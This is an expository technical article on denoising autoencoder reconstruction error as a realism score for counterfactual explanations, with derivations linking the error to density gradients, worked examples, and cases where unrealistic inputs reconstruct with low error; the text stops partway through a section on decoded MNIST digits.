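# Denoising autoencoder reconstruction error as a measure of how realistic a generated input is

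## What the measure is and how it is computed

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that takes noisy data, such as a noisy image, and estimates the clean version. Its reconstruction error is the distance between its input and its output. Researchers who make artificial data points (generated inputs) often use this error to measure how realistic an input is, meaning how well it fits the data distribution, the probability distribution that the real data come from. They train the network only on real data, pass a generated input through it, and treat a small error as a sign that the input is realistic. Most of this work uses small tables and small images, such as the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.

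Much of the demand for such a measure comes from research on counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input, made so that a classifier changes its prediction. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with Alice, a mortgage applicant whom a bank's classifier rejects on her income, credit score, education and age. One counterfactual is Alice's record with $10,000 more income, which the classifier accepts. In its basic form, the search for a counterfactual $x'$ of an input $x$ solves

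$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ the desired label and $d$ a distance. Nothing in this problem requires $x'$ to resemble any applicant who ever lived. Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021), in *CounteRGAN*, give the example of a house with a negative number of bedrooms, and they met a real case of the same kind in COMPAS, a dataset of arrests in Florida: a gradient-based search turned a defendant with three prior offences into one with minus six. The problem has not gone away. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, report that leading methods still often return unrealistic instances.

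Anyone would notice that a generated input with minus six offences is unrealistic. But Nemirovsky and colleagues altered all 10,000 MNIST test images with each method they compared, which is too many to check by hand, so an automatic score is desirable.

### Autoencoders and the data manifold

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction $r(x)$ with the same shape as the input. Training adjusts both to make $\|x - r(x)\|^2$ small on average over the training data. Bengio (2013) points out in *Deep Learning of Representations* that without some restriction, the network could learn $r(x) = x$, which would give zero error on every input, including static.

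One restriction is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input. The digit autoencoder in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) compresses 784 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 numbers. The network has to use those numbers to encode patterns that recur in the training data.

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a clean example from a corrupted version. The code need not be small, because a network that simply copied its input would reproduce the corruption. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) corrupted each training example by setting a fixed share of its components to zero. Much of the theory that relates reconstruction error to probability density assumes Gaussian noise instead, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that noise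 is the noise level.

Some studies use a variational autoencoder, which adds a penalty during training that pulls the codes towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. This makes it possible to draw a random code and decode it into a new data point (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022, *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Plain, denoising and variational autoencoders have different training objectives, so a result for one does not necessarily hold for the others.

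The reason to expect reconstruction error to reflect realism is geometric. An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Real digits lie near a thin surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Moving along the surface changes a digit's slant or thickness, while moving off it produces marks that no one would write. Vincent and colleagues describe corruption as moving a data point off the surface and the trained network as moving it back, with larger steps for points farther away. The realism measure uses the length of that step to estimate how far the input was from the surface before corruption.

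### The procedure

1. Train the network on real data, adding fresh noise to each example and asking for the clean version back.
2. Feed in the generated input $x$ without any added noise.
3. Compute the direct error, $\|x - r(x)\|^2$.
4. Average over all the inputs that a method has generated.
5. Compute the same average on held-out real data and on pure random noise, and read the score against this reference range.

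The last step matters because the raw number has no natural unit. Nemirovsky and colleagues give a reference range for each of their three datasets:

| Dataset | Held-out real data | Random noise | Noise ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (784 pixels) | 3.89 | 11.99 | 3.1 |
| Diabetes patients (8 features) | 1.844 | 2.443 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS arrests (29 features) | 0.87 | 5.43 | 6.2 |

An average of 5 on MNIST would be about a seventh of the way from the score for real digits to the score for random noise. On the diabetes data, random numbers score only a third higher than actual patients, so the measure can't easily distinguish a slightly unusual patient from an ordinary one. The lower end of the range is the average for real inputs, not their minimum, so generated inputs can score below it. *CounteRGAN* reports mean scores below it for some methods.

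There is a second way to compute an error from the same network. The corrupt-and-restore error adds noise to the generated input first, and compares the restored version with the input as it was before the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\|x - r(x + \varepsilon)\|^2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Training with Gaussian noise makes this quantity small on real data. Published realism scores normally use the direct error instead, which measures how well the network reproduces a clean input, a slightly different task from the one it was trained on.

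To compare the two errors in a simple case, suppose the real data are spread along a very long horizontal line in the plane, and a perfectly trained network moves every point vertically onto the line. A generated input at height $h$ above the line has direct error $h^2$, its squared distance from the data. For the corrupt-and-restore error, the noise also pushes the input sideways. The network cannot undo that push because all positions along the line are equally likely, so the error is $h^2 + \sigma^2$. The two errors rank inputs identically in this case, but they may rank them differently when the data lie on a curved surface or the network is imperfect.

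### Choices that change the number

Of the settings that a reader of a published score may not know, the noise level $\sigma$ affects the score most. With $\sigma$ close to zero, the network can nearly copy its input, so every input gets a small error. With a very large $\sigma$, it outputs something like an average data point, so even real inputs get a large error. Bottleneck size has a similar effect, because a wide bottleneck preserves more of the input, whether or not the input is realistic. The main text of *CounteRGAN* gives neither the noise level nor the bottleneck size.

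The reconstruction error also depends on how the features are scaled. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared error by 65,025. In a table, errors in incomes measured in dollars would far outweigh errors in ages, so researchers usually standardise numerical features first. The choice of scaling then determines how much an error of one year in age counts relative to an error of one prior offence.

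Squaring the distances before averaging them can change which method scores better. If one method's two counterfactuals lie at distances 1 and 7 from their reconstructions, and a rival's both lie at 4.5, the first method has the lower plain average (4 against 4.5), but the rival has the lower average of squares (20.25 against 25). *CounteRGAN* is ambiguous about which it uses, because its formula has the squared norm but its text refers to the L2 norm. Its reported error of 11.99 for uniform noise suggests that it does not square. For uniform noise on 784 pixels, even the best constant output, mid-grey everywhere, leaves an expected squared error of 784/12, or about 65. A squared error of 11.99 would therefore mean that a network trained on digits had reproduced four-fifths of the variation in the noise, which seems unlikely, whereas an unsquared distance of 11.99 is unremarkable.

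### Realism, validity and plausibility

Realism, in the sense of fit to the data distribution, is easy to confuse with two neighbouring properties. Validity is whether a person can confidently give the input a label from the task's domain. A handwritten 7 in black on white is perfectly valid, yet it is unrealistic for MNIST, where the digits are white on black. Conversely, a real scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 belongs to the data distribution and has no clear label. (The counterfactual literature, including Verma and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues, uses "valid" for something else, namely that the model's output changed as intended.)

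An input is plausible to a human viewer if it looks like something one would expect to come across. People can fail to notice that an input doesn't fit the data distribution. Van Looveren and Klaise describe a house valued below £500,000 whose counterfactual has more bedrooms but the same floor area. The counterfactual looks ordinary and is fairly close to the housing data as a whole, but it is not close to the houses that actually sell above £500,000. A viewer may also find an input odd even though similar ones are common in the data. Nemirovsky and colleagues note that whether a house with an extreme layout is realistic depends on the place and the society.

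An autoencoder trained on unlabelled data has information only about the data distribution. Researchers have tested separately whether its error also tracks validity or human judgement.

### Where the measure came from

The idea predates deep learning. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a small network that steered a test vehicle from a 30-by-32 camera image, with a second set of outputs added to reconstruct the image from the same hidden units. There were far fewer hidden units than pixels, so they encoded only features common in training, such as road edges and lane markings, and the network reconstructed unfamiliar roads poorly. On a quarter-mile stretch that changed from a single lane to a two-lane street, reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92.

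That figure is impressive for one short drive, but it validates the error as a predictor of bad steering, not of realism. Pomerleau credited the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations, and a modern network trained on varied data may not meet those conditions. He computed the error as one minus the correlation between the image and its reconstruction, rather than as squared distance, because brightness and contrast can differ between the two even on a familiar road, and Euclidean distance would count that difference as error.

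Others applied the principle to novelty detection, or flagging data unlike the training set. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995), Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck built a classifier on the expectation that an autoencoder would accurately reconstruct only positive examples of a concept. Petsche, Darken and colleagues at Siemens trained a network to reconstruct spectra recorded from healthy motors, and found larger errors for faulty motors in laboratory tests.

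Pomerleau's road images and the Siemens motor spectra were recordings, and nobody had shaped them to reconstruct well. That changed when the error entered explanation methods. In 2018 Dhurandhar and colleagues added an autoencoder term to the objective of their search, which Van Looveren and Klaise write as

$$L_{\mathrm{AE}} = \gamma \cdot \|x_0 + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\|_2^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, $\delta$ the change made to it, AE the autoencoder and $\gamma$ a weight. The search now lowers the error directly, so a low error on its results is weaker evidence of realism than it would be for an input that arose some other way.

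Van Looveren and Klaise found another weakness in this term, which penalises an image for being unlike digits in general but not for being unlike its new class. In a search that started from a 5, the classifier read the counterfactual as a 3, but the image still looked like a 5 and the autoencoder reconstructed it as one. They therefore trained one plain autoencoder per class and proposed a ratio, IM1, which divides the error under the new class's autoencoder by the error under the original class's. The false 3 scored 1.81, so the autoencoder for 5s reconstructed it much better than the one for 3s. A counterfactual 6 that they considered interpretable scored 1.04, which is better but still slightly closer to the original class. A companion metric, IM2, compares the reconstruction from the new class's autoencoder with that from an autoencoder trained on all classes.

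Nemirovsky and colleagues cited both works as inspiration. They returned to a single network for all classes, made it a denoising autoencoder, and reported its error as "realism". Other researchers use plain autoencoders for the same purpose. *NICE* (2021) gives its search a reward for lowering the error, which serves as a proxy for plausibility, and *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) reports the error as a measure of whether a counterfactual is "in sample".

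### What the practice assumes

Reconstruction error can measure realism only if the autoencoder reconstructs real inputs well, including ones it was not trained on. This is easy to check with held-out data, and the diabetes figures above show that it can hold only weakly.

For the measure to work, unrealistic inputs must also reconstruct badly. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes the premise behind reconstruction-based detection as "commonly assumed". Training does not enforce high error on unrealistic inputs, because the only ones it includes are the noisy copies. Bengio once believed that the error should be small only near the data, but wrote in 2013 that newer results contradicted this.

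Comparing two scores also requires the error to rise with distance from the data. *NICE* explicitly treats a higher error as meaning that a point is farther from the manifold. This is exactly true in the toy case of the line, but only because the network there projects every point in the plane correctly. A real network is trained only at the points the noise reaches, so its output beyond them is unconstrained.

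Errors have to be comparable across different kinds of input. An average over ten digit classes counts an error of 4 on a 1 the same as an error of 4 on an 8, although a 1 has much less ink to reconstruct. Van Looveren and Klaise divide IM2 by the summed absolute pixel values of the counterfactual to make it comparable across classes. *CounteRGAN* defines the direct error without this correction.

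## Theory: what a denoising autoencoder's error says about density

For an ideal denoising autoencoder, with unlimited training data and no limit on the functions it can represent, the direct error has an exact formula. The error depends on how steeply the density changes around the input, not on how high the density is. A perfect measure of fit to the data distribution would be lowest where the data are densest and would rise steadily as they thin out, so even an ideal network's direct error is not a perfect measure.

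### The density-gradient result

Let $y = x + \varepsilon$ be a real data point $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. Many clean points could have produced the same $y$. Under squared loss, the best output is the average of these candidates, each weighted by its probability given $y$:

$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = \frac{\int x\, g_\sigma(y-x)\, p(x)\, dx}{p_\sigma(y)}, \qquad p_\sigma(y) = \int g_\sigma(y-x)\, p(x)\, dx.$$

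Here $p$ is the density of the real data, $g_\sigma$ is the density of the Gaussian noise, and $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. We call $p_\sigma$ the "smoothed density" because it is a blurred copy of $p$.

The slope of a bell curve equals the curve itself times a simple factor: $\nabla_y\, g_\sigma(y-x) = \frac{x-y}{\sigma^2}\, g_\sigma(y-x)$. Rearranging gives

$$x\, g_\sigma(y-x) = y\, g_\sigma(y-x) + \sigma^2 \nabla_y\, g_\sigma(y-x).$$

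Putting this into the numerator above splits it into two integrals, $y\,p_\sigma(y)$ and $\sigma^2 \nabla p_\sigma(y)$. Dividing both by $p_\sigma(y)$ leaves

$$r(y) = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y).$$

The last term contains the gradient of the log density, called the score. It points in the direction where the density rises fastest, and its length is the relative rate of that rise. The ideal network therefore moves each input toward higher density, and moves it farther where that rate is higher.

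*On the exact relationship between the denoising function and the data distribution* (Arponen, Herranen and Valpola, 2017) gives this proof, which holds at any noise level. The identity is much older than autoencoders. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) credits it to statistical work by Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961). *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, 2011) brought it to denoising autoencoders. Vincent showed that if a network is built so that $r(x) - x$ is always the gradient of some function, training it to remove noise is equivalent to fitting that gradient to the gradient of the smoothed density. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) proved, without restricting the network's internal design, that the best possible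 reconstruction function follows the gradient of the data density itself as the noise shrinks towards zero.

Substituting a noise-free input $x$ for $y$ gives the direct error:

$$\|x - r(x)\|^2 = \sigma^4\, \|\nabla \log p_\sigma(x)\|^2.$$

The error does not depend on the height of the density. Dividing the density everywhere around an input by a thousand would leave its relative slope unchanged, so the error would be the same.

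In the simple case where the data form a single round Gaussian cluster, the direct error ranks all inputs exactly as the density does, because the slope of the log density grows in proportion to the distance from the centre.

If the cluster is stretched, the direct error and the density can rank inputs differently. Suppose that after smoothing, the data form a long thin cloud with a standard deviation of 10 lengthwise and 1 across. One input lies 30 units from the centre lengthwise, and another lies 1 unit from the centre across. The density at the first is about 55 times lower. But the slope of the log-density there is only 30/100, or 0.3, against 1 at the second, so its direct error, which depends on the square of the slope, is about eleven times smaller. The first input is like a cleanly written digit with an extreme slant, and the second is like an ordinary digit with a slight smudge,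 which the direct error penalises much more than the slant.

### Places where the slope vanishes

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, notes that the gradient of the density is zero at local maxima and can also be zero at local minima. An ideal network leaves an input at either kind of point unchanged, so the direct error is zero at both.

A 2008 paper by Ranzato and colleagues treated reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity equal to the negative log density up to a constant, so low error would mean high density. Alain and Bengio contrast this with their own result, in which the error is the squared size of the energy's slope, multiplied by $\sigma^4$.

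To illustrate the difference, they trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with $\sigma = 0.01$. They then drew $r(x) - x$ as an arrow at each point on a grid. Close to the spiral, the arrows pointed to the nearest part of it and shrank almost to nothing. They also shrank almost to nothing halfway between two arms of the spiral, where there were no data. The arrows on either side of the halfway line pointed in opposite directions, toward different arms, so they had to pass through zero in between.

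The experiment shows that a trained network can behave as the theory predicts. It doesn't show how often networks do, because Alain and Bengio ran the training several times and picked the two "most visually appealing" outcomes. The argument about reversing arrows applies more generally, to any continuous reconstruction function and any two separate regions of dense data. In more than one dimension, though, the reversal only forces the part of the arrow pointing across the gap to become zero, and the arrow may still have some length along the gap. The whole arrow is zero at a saddle point, the equivalent of a mountain pass between two peaks.

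### A worked example with two clusters

A one-dimensional case puts numbers on the problem. These figures are an original calculation, not a published result. Let the real data form two equally large Gaussian clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let an ideal network train on them with $\sigma = 0.5$. Smoothing raises the variance of each cluster from 1 to 1.25, and the formula for $r$ becomes

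$$r(x) - x = 0.2\,\bigl(3 \tanh(2.4x) - x\bigr).$$

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is almost exactly 1 once $x$ passes 1.5, so beyond that point the network moves each input a fifth of the way towards 3. Around zero, tanh changes sign, and the network switches from moving inputs towards one cluster to moving them towards the other.

| Input | Smoothed density | Direct error | Corrupt-and-restore error |
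|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (centre of a cluster) | 0.178 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0 (midway between clusters) | 0.010 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Judged by the direct error, an input at 0 is as realistic as one at the centre of a cluster and more realistic than one at 4, even though the smoothed density is about 12 times higher at 4. Real points have an average direct error of about 0.04, so the input at 0 also scores as more realistic than a typical real point. Between 0 and about 0.7, the error rises as the density rises, although it should fall if it measured realism correctly.

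This matters only for inputs within 0.17 of the midpoint, which score better than the average real point. A randomly placed input would seldom land there, but a counterfactual search can end there. If a classifier separates the two clusters at 0, the basic minimum-distance search from any point in the left-hand cluster ends just to the right of 0, where the direct error is near zero and the data are sparse. Methods that push the counterfactual deeper into its new class would avoid this.

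The example may also explain why some methods in the comparison by Nemirovsky and colleagues had lower reconstruction error than held-out real data. Most real points lie on a slope of the density, so an algorithm that places its outputs at the centre of a cluster, or in the gap between clusters, gets a lower average error.

The corrupt-and-restore error puts 3, 4 and 0 in the right order. If noise pushes an input at 0 slightly to the right, the network takes it for a member of the right-hand cluster and moves it farther right, so the restored point ends up well away from where it started. At 3, the network undoes a fifth of every push. Alain and Bengio derived a general version of this for small noise. Averaged over the data,

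$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - r(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - r(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2 \left\|\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\|_F^2\right].$$

The first term is the direct error, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. They also showed that for small noise $\partial r/\partial x$ is close to $I + \sigma^2 \nabla^2 \log p(x)$, where $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log density. The response is therefore weak at a peak, where the log density curves downwards, and strong in a valley, where it curves upwards. Adding noise makes the error sensitive to curvature as well as slope, and curvature distinguishes the valley at 0 from the peak at 3.

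The corrupt-and-restore error still depends on the slope and curvature of the density rather than its height, so it can rank inputs wrongly. In the last row of the table, the input at 6, three standard deviations beyond the centre of the right-hand cluster, has half the density of the input at 0 but a lower error, 0.52 against 0.64. The error also fails on the thin cloud. For a single Gaussian of any shape, the added noise contributes the same amount at every input, so the corrupt-and-restore error ranks inputs in the same order as the direct error.

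### Recovering the density itself

Heights can be recovered from slopes by adding the slopes up along a path. In the notation above,

$$\log p_\sigma(b) - \log p_\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int_a^b \bigl(r(x) - x\bigr) \cdot dx.$$

In the two-cluster example, the integral from 0 to 4 gives a log density difference of 2.51, or a density ratio of 12.3, which matches the table. The integral therefore shows that 0 is a poor fit, even though 0 gets a perfect score by the same network's direct error. Alain and Bengio used a version of this sum, with evenly spaced points on a straight line, to decide which steps to accept when sampling from a learned distribution.

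The sum is the same along every path only if $r(x) - x$ is the gradient of some function, and in a trained network it may not be. If the arrows $r(x) - x$ circulate around a point, someone following them would keep climbing yet return to the start, which cannot happen on a real hill. To rule this out, the derivatives of $r$ must be symmetric, so that $\partial r_i/\partial x_j = \partial r_j/\partial x_i$ for every pair of features. For the network in the spiral experiment, which computes $r(x) = c + V\tanh(b + Wx)$, this requires $V$ to be the transpose of $W$. Alain and Bengio got much better results without that constraint. They also note that imposing it produces an energy whose density has an infinite total, so it is not a probability density.

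They concluded that the exact design matters little if the network is flexible enough to come close to the ideal function. That seems reasonable for sampling, which needs only rough differences over short steps. The direct error, however, is then the length of a vector that approximates a gradient but may not be the gradient of any density. Some designs avoid this problem. *Scoring and Classifying with Gated Auto-encoders* (2014) shows that the reconstruction step of a gated autoencoder, which models pairs of inputs, is the gradient of an energy, and integrates that gradient to obtain a score.

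A second obstacle is that the path may cross regions with no data. Guth and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero but with different spreads. In so many dimensions, nearly all the data lie close to two spheres, one inside the other. A model they fitted to the density gradient alone learned it accurately only where the data lay. Any path from one sphere to the other crosses a region where the learned gradient was inaccurate, so the model got the relative density of the two components wrong.

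Noise fills these gaps. If there is enough of it, the clusters spread until they overlap, and the network gets training examples in between. Combining many noise levels then yields the density without any path through empty space. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, found an exact formula of this kind. Let $e(x, \gamma)$ be the corrupt-and-restore error of an ideal denoiser at noise level $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, so that $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

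$$-\log p(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty \left(\frac{d}{1+\gamma} - e(x,\gamma)\right) d\gamma.$$

The derivation compares noisy copies of a single input $x$ with noisy copies of the data in general. When the noise is overwhelming, the two are indistinguishable. As $\gamma$ grows they separate, and Kong and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, grows at a rate of exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} e(x, \gamma)$. An input unlike the rest of the data becomes distinguishable sooner and accumulates more error as $\gamma$ grows. For continuous data the accumulated error is infinite, so the formula instead accumulates the difference between $e(x, \gamma)$ and the average error for standard Gaussian data, $d/(1+\gamma)$, which gives a finite total.

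It is easy to check the formula on standard Gaussian data. The ideal denoiser shrinks each noisy input towards zero, and its error works out as

$$e(x,\gamma) = \frac{\|x\|^2 + \gamma d}{(1+\gamma)^2}.$$

The bracket in the integral becomes $(d - \|x\|^2)/(1+\gamma)^2$, which integrates to $d - \|x\|^2$. The right-hand side is then $\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, the negative log density of a standard Gaussian.

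In the two-cluster example, the input at 0 has the larger corrupt-and-restore error at $\sigma = 0.5$. At $\sigma = 3$ the input at 6 has the larger error, about 10.6 against 3.6, because heavy noise hides the gap between the clusters but 6 is still far from both. The formula combines the errors at all noise levels. Half the difference in error, added up over those levels, is $\log 2$, which correctly makes 6 half as dense as 0. A realism score from one network with one noise level uses only the error at that level, and no single level is guaranteed to rank inputs correctly.

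The error is more informative at some noise levels than at others. Kong and colleagues point out that at very high noise, the noisy data look Gaussian whatever the original distribution was, and that at very low noise, a simple linear denoiser does as well as any other. The errors differ most from those for Gaussian data at the noise levels in between.

The formula is exact only for an ideal denoiser. An imperfect one can only raise the average error over the data, so it overestimates the negative log density on average. For an individual input, however, the error can also be too low. For example, a network that returned the same handwritten 3 for every input would have a corrupt-and-restore error of zero on that 3. Averages over thousands of images are therefore more reliable than a score for one counterfactual.

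Guth and colleagues avoid the integral by training a network to output the density directly. Their network takes a noisy image and the noise variance $t$, and returns a single number $U(y,t)$, an estimate of the negative log density of the noisy data. Training uses two requirements. The gradient of $U$ with respect to the image has to remove noise well, as in a denoising autoencoder. The rate at which $U$ changes with the noise variance has to satisfy a second identity,

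$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\|y - x\|^2}{2t^2} \,\middle|\, y\right],$$

which ties the estimates at different noise levels together. At the highest noise level the data are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose density is known, and that fixes the constant. Because the network outputs one number and its arrows are the gradient of that number, circulating arrows cannot occur.

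In the 1,000-dimensional example, this method recovered the density, which the gradient alone had not done. On ImageNet64, a collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, its average negative log density on test images was 3.36 bits per dimension (lower is better), compared with 2.99 to 3.81 for other methods. Differences in how researchers prepare the images can shift these figures by 0.5 or more, so the result suggests that the method is competitive but doesn't establish its rank. Even though it also learned the density, the method removed noise slightly better than an ordinary denoiser of the same design at most noise levels. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the approach to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

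A different remedy keeps the direct error and changes the training. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, define a probability density from the reconstruction error itself:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\left(-\frac{\|x - r(x)\|^2}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ makes the total probability 1. Maximising the likelihood of the data under this definition lowers the error on real inputs, as usual. It also raises the error on points sampled from the model, which tend to be points that the network reconstructs well, whether or not they resemble the data. If training succeeds, the two effects balance when the model's density matches the data, and a low error then does mean a high density. Ordinary training has no such second step. Yoon and colleagues remark that ranking by error and ranking by likelihood rarely coincide in other models,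 and they name denoising autoencoders as an example. *NAE, Statistically* (2026) makes the same point about standard autoencoders, which lack the constant $\Omega$. The cost is that every training step needs fresh samples from the model, and with poor samples the learned density can be badly wrong.

### Conditions on the result

The density-gradient formula requires additive Gaussian noise and squared loss. With other kinds of corruption, the ideal output is still the average of the clean points that could have produced the input, as Arponen and colleagues note, but that average no longer has a simple relation to the density gradient. The formula doesn't cover the original denoising autoencoders of Vincent and colleagues, which set a share of the components to zero, or networks with a cross-entropy loss, a common choice for images. Alain and Bengio left open how to extend it to other kinds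 of corruption and other losses.

The theory only partly covers other kinds of autoencoder. Alain and Bengio proved a matching result for a network trained on clean data with a penalty on $\|\partial r/\partial x\|^2$, and they believed the analysis held for regularised autoencoders in general. They based this belief on an intuition about competing pressures on the network and gave no proof. The theorem also doesn't address bottlenecks, and their spiral network had 500 times as many hidden units as inputs. A network with a tight bottleneck may be unable to represent the ideal function. Its error then includes the detail the bottleneck discards, which may have little to do with the density gradient.

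Converting the error into a slope requires knowing the noise level. Without it, the direct error still gives relative slopes, which are enough to compare inputs within one network. Doubling $\sigma$ multiplies the direct error by 16 where the smoothed density keeps the same slope, so published scores from networks with different or unreported noise levels are not on a common scale.

A large $\sigma$ also changes which density the error describes. The network then learns what Alain and Bengio call a "blurry" version of the data density, which lacks the details of interest. In the two-cluster example, smoothing at $\sigma = 3$ merges the clusters into a single hump whose peak is at 0, in the middle of the gap. The direct error is zero there and about 0.59 at the centre of each cluster, so the emptiest place between the clusters gets the best score. With real data, if the noise level were high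 enough to merge two classes of digit, an image halfway between them would get the best score.

A small $\sigma$ keeps the detail but weakens the signal. For the input at 4, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the ideal direct error from 0.04 to about 0.000006. The error from any flaw in the trained network, such as detail lost at a bottleneck, can easily exceed that. Small noise also shrinks the region around the data where training constrains the output.

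*Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) explains that denoising training in practice targets the smoothed density of the finite training set, which has a small Gaussian bump around each example. An autoencoder with unlimited capacity would therefore reconstruct any input as a weighted average of the training examples, with nearly all the weight on the nearest one at low noise. The direct error of a new input would then be its squared distance from the nearest training example, so even an ordinary digit would get a substantial error if it was not in the training set.

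Real networks generally do something more useful, either because they cannot memorise so completely or because their design favours smoother functions. Guth and colleagues tested this by training separate models on two non-overlapping halves of ImageNet64. With enough training images, the two models assigned nearly the same log density to any image, so their estimates depended little on which images they had seen. This is good evidence that large modern denoisers learn something about the distribution beyond the training set. It is not known whether the small autoencoders in the counterfactual literature do the same.

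The mismatch between noisy training inputs and clean test inputs is large for images. In 784 dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ almost always moves an image by a distance close to $0.1 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 2.8. The network therefore trains on images about that far from clean ones, and almost never on a clean image. The formula for the ideal network also applies to clean inputs, but a trained network has to extrapolate to them. The corrupt-and-restore error avoids this extrapolation for real data because it adds the same amount of noise as in training.

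## Constructed cases in which unrealistic inputs reconstruct well

Even an ideal denoising autoencoder has a direct error of zero on some inputs in the gap between two clusters. Trained networks can also have tiny errors on inputs far outside the data, as researchers have shown by constructing such inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) constructs them for plain autoencoders, in a setting that otherwise matches the realism measure.

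### Zero error at any distance

The simplest case is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each point by its position along the first few of them. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be those directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Once the mean is zero, a row vector $x$ has the code $xV$, and its reconstruction is $r(x) = xVV^T$. Now choose any code $c$ at all and build the input $a = cV^T$. Since $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

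$$r(a) = cV^T V V^T = cV^T = a,$$

and the error is zero. Nothing limits the length of $c$, so $a$ can be as far from the data as one likes. Moving away from one data point could bring $a$ closer to another, so Bouman and Heskes start from the outer edge of the projected data and move outwards, which increases the distance to all of them.

A linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions, has the same flaw. At its optimum, the encoder is $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder is $C^{-1}V^T$. $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel, which leaves the PCA formula. Much of this argument goes back to Bourlard and Kamp (1988).

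For example, suppose the data lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). PCA with one direction moves every point perpendicularly onto the line through that segment, which extends beyond (1, 1). The point (100, 100) is already on the line, so its squared error is 0. The point (0.6, 0.4) moves to (0.5, 0.5), a change of 0.1 in each coordinate, so its squared error is 0.02. If the coordinates were an applicant's scaled income and savings, the measure would rate someone with a hundred times the highest income and savings on record as more realistic than someone with slightly more income than usual for their savings.

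### Networks with ReLU units

Most modern autoencoders are not linear. They commonly use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. With a large enough bias, a single ReLU unit passes on its input unchanged for all the diagonal data and also at (100, 100), so the error there is again 0.

Larger ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces, with a boundary between pieces wherever a unit switches on or off. Bouman and Heskes argue that no more units switch beyond the edge of the data. From there on, the network is a single linear function, and the PCA argument applies approximately.

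The more closely this last piece copies its input, the farther the low error extends. Suppose the reconstruction moves by $u$ for every step $v$ away from the data. After $t$ steps the error is $\|e + t(v-u)\|^2$, where $e$ is the difference between input and reconstruction at the edge. If $e$ is negligible, the steps have length 1, and $u$ points the same way as $v$ but is 1% shorter, the error is only 0.01 after 10 steps and reaches 1 after 100. If $u$ equals $v$, the error stays negligible at any distance.

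Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders to compress points in the plane to a single number, then mapped where the mean squared error fell below 0.1. When the data were a single round cluster of 100 points, a ReLU network reconstructed a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. Such regions were larger when the data were 100 points along a noisy parabola.

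With two clusters, there was also a region of low error between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible had barely changed from their random starting values. Sigmoid units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, did much better on a single cluster, and the region of low error ended at about the edge of the data. With two clusters, they still gave low error in between. One sigmoid handled each cluster, and where the two sigmoids overlapped, their combined output happened to be close to the input. The error there was lower than for many real points, though not all. Replacing ReLUs with sigmoids is therefore only a partial solution, and deep networks of sigmoids are hard to train.

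### Decoded digits

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on some of the MNIST digits. Its code had only two numbers, so they could search the codes on a grid. They decoded each code into an image, passed the image back through the network, and computed its reconstruction error.

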